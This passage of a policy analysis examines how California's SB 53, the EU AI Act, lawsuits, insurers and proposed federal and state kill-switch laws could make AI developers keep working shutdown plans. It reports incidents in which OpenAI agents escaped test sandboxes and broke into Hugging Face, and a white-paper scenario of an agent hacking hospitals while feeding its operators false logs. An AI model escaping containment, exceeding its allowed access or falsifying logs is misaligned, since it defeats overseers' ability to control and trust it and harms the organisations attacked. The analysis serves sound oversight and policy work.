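SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, and the counting method may matter as much as the maximum fine. Suppose a developer promises four drills a year and holds none, saving the $2 million that preparation cost in the earlier example. If the state has a 50% chance of finding out and treats the missed drills as one violation, the expected fine is at most $500,000. If it counts each drill separately, the expected fine could reach $2 million, wiping out the savings.

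The EU fines companies for breaching the AI Act rather than their own frameworks. A company that signs the code of practice and then ignores its framework weakens its evidence of compliance, but the Commission would still have to show which duty in the Act it broke. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information. When setting a fine, it must take account of commitments made under the code, so signing may reduce the amount.

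### False and misleading statements

SB 53 bans any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose a developer's head of safety tells a conference that the company can cut off any frontier model within an hour. If its last realistic drill took 40 minutes, the statement was probably reasonable, even if a real emergency later takes three hours. If the drill took two hours and she knew it, the exception wouldn't protect the company. If the company had never held a drill, she might have sincerely believed what she said, but a court could ask what she based it on. A company therefore has a reason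 to test its plan before making reassuring public claims about it.

The ban on misleading statements about risk covers interviews and blog posts as well as the framework. A company can avoid it by not making its boldest promises, but not by moving them into another document.

### Enforcement so far

California appears not to have fined anyone under SB 53. The main enforcement action arising from the Hugging Face break-in relies on older laws. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) dates the formal investigation to August and a subpoena to late September. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16.

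The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

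No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

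The older laws could cost developers more than SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of $1,250 per violation, about $302 million in total, against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

SB 53 could still apply to OpenAI's conduct. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported officials' view that the break-in was not a critical safety incident, which means OpenAI did not have to report it. But a developer can break its own framework without any critical safety incident, so the attorney general could bring a claim that OpenAI did so if he found a commitment specific enough to have been broken.

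Private groups have also sued. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with Public Citizen and two other groups on November 12, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under that law, and they must show that they lost money or property, so the case could fail before a judge examines any of the companies' safety plans.

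In Europe, the Commission's enforcement powers are four months old, and it does not appear to have announced a fine under them.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's commitments are spread over two public documents, and only one is clearly enforceable under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 as its official framework under California law and its public summary under the EU code. The company says this document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

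The separation matters most for models still in development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical" capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Frontier Governance Framework's clearest prohibition is on deploying a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and that framework covers internal models only "in some cases". The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was internal, so the stricter promise for such models was in the *Preparedness Framework*, which the state would find harder to enforce.

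The state could counter that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition, and OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. The company could answer that it clearly designated one of them as its framework. No court has decided the question, and the ban on misleading statements applies to both documents either way.

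Even within the official framework, some passages would be much easier to enforce than others.

| What OpenAI wrote | Could the state show a breach? |
|---|---|
| It maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan | Only if there were no plan |
| Incidents are "triaged, investigated, escalated, and remediated as appropriate" under that plan | Perhaps, but the state would need the internal plan and would have to dispute what was appropriate |
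| It "may" hold a retrospective after an incident "if needed" | Almost certainly not |
| "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | Perhaps, using network logs, though "by default" allows exceptions |
| It publishes material changes within 30 days | Yes, by comparing dates |

The second row is relevant to whether the unpublished response plan is binding. Because the public framework says staff follow that plan when handling incidents, the attorney general could argue that ignoring the plan also violates the framework. The 30-minute rule for ruling out a false alert could then be enforceable even though OpenAI put it in an internal document.

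OpenAI's later account casts doubt on the sentence about sandboxes, in which "egress" means outgoing network traffic. OpenAI said that its staff noticed agents reaching the internet from closed tests in the same week of May that it published the sentence. The framework also lists "27/7/365 incident response capabilities", presumably meaning 24 hours a day. The error suggests that the staff on call had not read the framework closely.

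Developers have good reasons to keep a legal minimum separate from more ambitious policies. OpenAI can try a stricter method under the Preparedness Framework without risking a fine if the method fails. Its legal department oversees changes to the official framework, which makes sense because the state can enforce that document. But readers may assume that everything OpenAI promises is equally enforceable. Anthropic has faced a similar complaint about its separate compliance framework.

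### Negligence suits

Someone harmed by a developer's slow response could sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car on an emergency call, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules can be evidence of what reasonable care requires. A jury can still decide that the rules were stricter or looser than reasonable care requires.

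SB 53 may also help plaintiffs prove negligence. California courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a plaintiff could argue that a developer that violates its framework also violates the statute. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general. Following the framework isn't a complete defence, though, because the act preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

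A written target can also help a victim work out damages. In the invented incident with the deleted records, the company without a plan took until 12:50 to stop deletions that had begun at 2:00. If it had promised to stop its agents within an hour of the first alert, the deadline would have been 3:10. Assuming a steady rate, about 89% of the deletions on its own service came after that deadline, and customers could claim for those records even if they couldn't show that the original fault was careless.

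Improving a plan after an incident carries less risk. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use later safety measures to prove earlier negligence, so OpenAI's 30-minute rule shouldn't count as proof that the company was careless in July.

Some plaintiffs may not need the plan. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, the ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, and the suit names Sam Altman personally. A strict product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective, so a well-rehearsed response would help the defendant less than it would against a negligence claim.

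### Insurers and investors

Insurers ask companies about their controls before selling them cover. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics company that had allegedly given false answers about using multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to give up the policy. An AI developer could lose its cover in the same way if it had never tested its shutdown control but told an insurer that it worked.

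Investors can use a published safety document as evidence that a company misled them. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds, partly over a security statement on its website. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about that statement proceed. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. Developers that sell shares to the public will be open to the same kind of claim. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Florida sued it.

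### Employees

An on-call engineer will probably know that a plan exists only on paper before any regulator does. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken the act.

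A detailed framework makes it much easier to show that the company has broken the act. An engineer can rarely show that her employer is creating a catastrophic risk, but if the framework commits the company to two rehearsals a year and she knows that none took place, she can report a violation without assessing the danger.

If the company punishes an employee after she makes a report, she has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the punishment would discourage her colleagues from speaking up.

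These rules cover employees, so they probably don't protect contractors or a cloud provider's engineers. Kodama and Chen point out that an older California law protects all employees who report a legal violation to the government or a suitable person at work. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes directly to a journalist.

In the EU, signatories to the code promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Since August 2026, staff whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection. They can report online to the AI Office.

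### Vague promises and privileged records

These risks give developers more reason to write vaguely, because missing a stated one-hour limit can lead to a whistleblower's report and a negligence claim as well as a fine. Companies may also promise less than they do, to leave a margin for when something goes wrong. Their practice might then be better than their documents, but outsiders couldn't tell, and a later manager could cut back without breaking any commitment.

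SB 53 can discourage developers from testing their emergency plans. Suppose a developer commits to stopping any model within an hour, but needs two hours in a realistic drill. It now has a record suggesting that it can't meet a legally binding commitment. The developer would have faced less legal risk if it had run an easy drill or none.

Another response is to route records through lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, though it doesn't protect the underlying facts. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who work on data breaches and found that lawyers often direct the investigation and discourage written reports or limit who sees them. A breached organization can then struggle to learn from the breach, because the engineers who need the findings may never get them in writing.

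Privilege doesn't always protect an incident report from disclosure. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs an outside firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would probably have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. An AI developer is likely to face the same argument about a review that its emergency plan already requires. It can keep legal advice separate from the facts by having engineers write a timeline for everyone involved in the response, while lawyers give their advice in another document.

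### What to publish and what to keep secret

Journalists were able to discover that BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico mistakenly listed walruses among the local wildlife because they could read the plan, but attackers could also read a published AI plan. The law can avoid most of this conflict between public scrutiny and security by setting different disclosure rules for different parts of the plan.

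| Information | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target times, frequency of drills, job titles with power to stop a model | Everyone | Outsiders can compare promises with results, and attackers gain little |
| Emergency contact for victims and researchers | Everyone | People outside the company may notice an incident first |
| Drill times and corrections | Everyone, with a short delay for security flaws | They show whether the plan works |
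| Full plan, alert thresholds, arrangements with cloud providers, failed drills in detail | The regulator | An attacker could stay just below a known threshold |
| Staff phone numbers, passwords, codes for verifying a request | The company, with inspectors checking them on site | An extra copy creates risk and no benefit |

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published plan where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Companies could most easily stretch the exception for trade secrets, since almost any internal procedure has some commercial value. The law doesn't require the developer to send anyone the full text, and no official checks in advance whether a redaction is necessary. The attorney general might have to issue a subpoena to find out.

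Subpoenas can produce redactions too. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. New York's original bill would have avoided some of this by requiring developers to give officials an unredacted plan on request.

Under SB 53, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports are also exempt from California's public-records law. The legislature reasoned that releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Before passing incident or whistleblower reports to other parts of government, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of whistleblowers' reports.

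The exemption stops a member of the public from requesting the state's copy. A plaintiff can still ask a court to order the developer to hand over its own records, because the exemption doesn't make the contents legally secret. A blanket exemption is harder to justify months after an incident, when the developer has fixed the flaw and others could learn from the report. An automatic review after, say, 180 days would let officials release whatever no longer needs protection.

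### Safe harbours and minimum contents

CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law, has a narrow safe harbour that would suit AI incidents. Once its reporting duty takes effect, plaintiffs won't be able to use a company's report as evidence against it, but they will still be able to use the underlying logs and other records. A similar rule for AI incidents would let a developer describe its mistakes candidly without creating evidence for plaintiffs, and victims could still bring claims.

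Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a broader defence, which covers certain data breach claims if the business created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably follows a recognised standard. This encourages smaller businesses to adopt good practice. A similar defence would be risky for frontier AI because no recognised standard exists yet for responding to loss of control, so it could protect a developer whose plan works only on paper.

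For AI, the safest kind of protection would cover failed drills. The state would not fine a developer for missing its own target in a drill if the developer reported the result promptly and corrected the fault by a set date. The protection would not cover real incidents. Developers could then set demanding targets and test them honestly, because a bad result would mean engineering work and some embarrassment but no fine.

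Safe harbours alone wouldn't stop companies from using vague wording such as "as appropriate". The law also needs to set minimum contents for plans, much as Britain's COMAH rules do for chemical plants' emergency plans. A short list would be enough: a role with authority to stop a model at any hour, a maximum time for doing so, a contact for victims, and dates for drills. A company could no longer reduce its legal risk by leaving these out, and its competitors would have to include them too.

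Some companies would then write only the minimum. That would still improve on OpenAI's published framework, which gives no time limit for stopping a model. The time limit is the hardest item to set, because an agent with access to live systems may need to be stopped within minutes, while a research tool could wait. The law could require each developer to propose a limit for each kind of use, allow a regulator to reject it, and require the regulator's permission to lengthen it later.

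## Proposed shutdown plans and government emergency orders

The government can also use a time limit in a developer's plan to estimate how quickly an emergency order could take effect. Officials can order a model stopped, but the developer's engineers have to carry out the order because officials have no access to the company's systems.

Before a developer can carry out a government's emergency shutdown order, someone at the company has to answer the call, confirm that the order is genuine, and know which copies of the model it covers. A developer with a working shutdown plan has already arranged this. Officials can fine a developer that hasn't, but the fine won't speed up the shutdown.

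The speed of the legal process matters too. In a hypothetical case, an official can sign an order within two hours or go to court, which takes two days. A developer with a working plan then needs one hour to stop the agent, while a developer without one needs ten.

| | Working plan | No working plan |
|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| Court order | 49 hours | 58 hours |

The plan saves nine hours in both cases, which is 75% of the total time when the official can act directly but only about 16% when a court takes two days.

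### SB 1047 and its veto

California's legislature tried to require shutdown plans in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model the developer controlled, including modified versions. The developer would also have had to describe in its safety protocol when it would do this, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

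AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board. The bill would not have let an official order a shutdown, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI was developing. He did not criticise the shutdown requirement.

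Newsom's first objection applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law also exempts smaller companies from its main duties, and it requires much less of large ones. The experts he convened after the veto wanted rules "commensurate with the associated risk", according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. They did not recommend a shutdown mechanism, popularly called a kill switch.

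### California's November 2026 recommendations

After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies on September 18 to draft new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch. A panel of four experts then advised on the state's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on November 18.

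According to the Governor of California's summary, the report recommends that companies develop verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to show they can shut down their models. The state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

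This proposal comes much closer than SB 53 to requiring a plan that works, if "verified" means tested in a live drill and not just reviewed on paper. The report proposes that the state should license auditors and suggests that officials, not companies, might assign them. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Having officials assign auditors would reduce that pressure.

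Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the state is considering several levels of intervention. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and let the state cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Baseline standards would apply to all AI developers, which partly addresses the governor's objection to SB 1047.

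None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

### The bills in Congress

The most direct federal counterpart is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to act if a system might cause catastrophic harm. The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director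 of national intelligence.

Three broader proposals would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain:

- The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan revised it in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
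- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy.
- The MONITOR Act is a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill among lawmakers. It leaked, and Politico published it in October. The table compares the four proposals. The details of FRONTIER's trigger and appeal come from the July version.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence and appeal | Outside checks |
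|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | The secretary must justify the order at an expedited hearing; federal courts in Washington can review it | Independent verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | For an emergency order, a "serious and immediate danger" | Commerce secretary | Results of government tests; sponsors promise due process | Government evaluators inside the company |
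| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model, which needs approval | New regulator | The developer has to obtain approval; ordinary court review of agency decisions, unless the bill replaces it | Independent verifiers |
| Anthropic's draft | A catastrophic risk that the Commerce Department can establish in court | Federal judge | The department must make a detailed case, and the judge owes it no deference | Evaluators who certify themselves |

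The SAFE AI Act would do the most to make developers prepare. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reporting. Models would also have to meet government standards, which could include a tested shutdown. But the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the commerce secretary could order a company to carry out a shutdown even if it had never been required to show that it could.

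The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it leaves a similar gap indefinitely. A regulator under the MONITOR Act could close the gap by requiring a successful drill before approving a model, much as the NRC requires an exercise before a new reactor starts up.

The July version of FRONTIER gave companies a strong reason to obey an order, because wilful violations would be a crime. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also lists penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is about 18% of a day's revenue, so paying the penalty might be cheaper than shutting down a popular model.

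Anthropic's draft would make an order much harder to obtain. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim still found improvements on FRONTIER, including provisions on company security and containment failure. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise its language on overriding state law and suggested that later proposals would address some other issues.

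Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican, was preparing his own kill switch bill that week, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote. Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants shutdown powers passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

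Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has separately set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

### Cutting off the electricity

If a developer couldn't or wouldn't obey an order, the government might try to cut power to the machines. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (October 2026), concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. If private companies refused to act, the government would realistically have to go through the courts to force a shutdown, which would take time.

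Officials would also face practical obstacles, starting with finding the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the data centres where companies train frontier models. Many of these sites also have backup power, which kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

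Colgan and colleagues rank cutting the power last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. The first three are monitoring the system, revoking its access and shutting down the model. An emergency response protocol should cover these three, which fall mainly to the developer, with help from cloud providers and the companies that deploy the model. Officials would have to go further only if these failed, turning first to the data centre's operator, then to network companies, and finally to the electricity supplier.

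To show how the early steps could fail, the white paper describes a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks, the firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm false logs. The agent runs on rented machines that the model's developer can't control, so the developer could have an excellent plan for its own service and still be unable to stop the agent.

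Contracts can provide part of the remedy. Before licensing a model for private use, a developer could require the customer to have its own shutdown procedure, a contact who can be reached at night, and monitoring that the agent can't alter.

The white paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This is a fair criticism of the emergency power in FRONTIER. It is less fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires developers to maintain the ability to shut systems down, or to California's recommendations, which came out three weeks later. Even these would not clearly help with the adapted agent unless they also covered the firm running it.

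The study covers only US authority over systems that can't quickly restart elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a shutdown is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

### What counts as an emergency

California's recommendations refer to an "emergency" and the SAFE AI outline to a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for corporate risk officers, objects that these terms depend on judgement rather than measurement. Without clearer criteria, officials would have to decide under pressure what the terms mean.

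The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the wording could matter. Cal OES decided the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold, and it probably would not have counted as an "imminent catastrophic risk" either. An official might more easily have called it a serious and immediate danger while the agents were still inside the company's servers. But Hugging Face had already stopped the agents by the time OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so an order would have come too late.

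Lawmakers can't list every future emergency, so some broad wording is hard to avoid. They could add a list of specific events that justify a short order. For example, an official could suspend an AI agent for 24 hours if the agent had broken into an outside system and its developer could not show within an hour that it had stopped every copy. A longer order would need evidence of continuing danger.

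The developer's plan could also clarify when the government may issue an emergency order. California's power would apply when a company refused to act, but a company that says it is still investigating hasn't clearly refused. If its verified protocol required it to stop an agent within an hour, missing that deadline could count as a refusal.

### Misuse of the power

A government that can shut down a model could use this power to punish a company it dislikes, help a competitor or suppress information. The concern is a practical one for AI companies. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, published in July by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, mentioned recent White House clampdowns on OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft largely to protect itself from the executive branch.

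Those clampdowns also suggest that the danger would remain even without a law. An emergency-powers statute can limit government action as well as authorise it. The July version of FRONTIER would have made its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would have received a copy of each order and a twice-yearly report on the use of the power.

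The harder question is whether a judge should review an order before or after it takes effect. Anthropic's approach gives developers the most protection, but an AI agent could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepared the case. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, though a judge deciding every technical question afresh would probably need longer. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would instead let the government issue emergency orders subject to prompt judicial review. A reasonable compromise would let an order take effect at once but expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. A developer could then lose three days of business to a mistaken order, which is serious but limited.

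### Hospitals and other customers

Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, compared a kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep. The comparison fits the duty to have a kill switch, but using one is riskier. Using an extinguisher rarely harms anyone, whereas shutting down a model that hospitals rely on might delay treatment and disrupt thousands of firms not involved in the incident.

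SB 1047 addressed this partly by requiring developers to consider the effects on critical infrastructure before a full shutdown. Officials could also order a less drastic measure. The AI Kill Switch Act covers slowing down or suspending a model as well as shutting it down, and California's layered approach would allow similar choices. In the hypothetical incident with the deleted records, removing one permission stopped the deletions and let most customers keep working.

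An official can order something narrower than a full shutdown only if the developer has built that option and knows which customers it would affect. A company without that information might have to shut everything down or persuade the government not to act. Customers also need plans. Bureau of AI advises firms that use outside models to work out how losing a model to a government order would affect their operations. A hospital could practise working without the model for an hour, even if no law requires it.

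Anthropic's draft rightly requires judges and officials to consider the harm a shutdown could cause, but they should also consider the harm from delay. If an agent is altering hospital prescriptions, patients could be harmed by shutting it down or by waiting to do so.

### Copies outside the developer's control

An order to a developer cannot stop copies of a model on other people's computers. SB 1047 reflected this by limiting a full shutdown to copies the developer controlled. Critics of emergency powers can therefore argue that the law would burden companies that keep control of their models while doing little about models anyone can download.

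The government could send emergency orders to whoever runs the copy. SB 1047 would have required companies operating large computing clusters to be able to shut down machines that customers were using to train or run models. A new law could apply the same duty to hosting companies and large deployers. This would help in the Brown scenario once officials had found the machines. The developer's staff could still help identify the model and recognise its behaviour.

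A shutdown plan doesn't help much with copies of a model on thousands of private computers or in countries that won't cooperate. So before a developer publishes a model's weights, a government would have to ask for evidence that the model would be acceptably safe without one.

### Conflict between state and federal law

The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on those grounds. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that likewise combined a federal power to block models with an override of state AI laws.

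Supporters of a single national rule point out that a developer can't easily stop a model only in California, so one state's order could affect customers everywhere. The 50 states might also each define an emergency differently. A developer might challenge a state's order as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. And a federal agency is better placed to know whether the model is supporting military or intelligence work.

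However, a federal power helps only if federal officials use it. ARI (2026) and its allies urged the Senate in September not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". The newer bills have moved toward this position. FRONTIER as revised, the SAFE AI draft and MONITOR would all leave stronger state laws in place.

If both levels of government keep the power to order shutdowns, most overlaps need not cause problems. When California orders a model to stop and the federal government has issued no order, the developer can stop it without disobeying either government. A real conflict would arise if a federal agency ordered the developer to keep the model running. A valid federal order would normally prevail, but engineers shouldn't have to settle a constitutional question during an emergency. Congress could require developers to obey the stop order until a federal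 official or a judge lifts it in writing, and could give both governments the same emergency phone number at each company.
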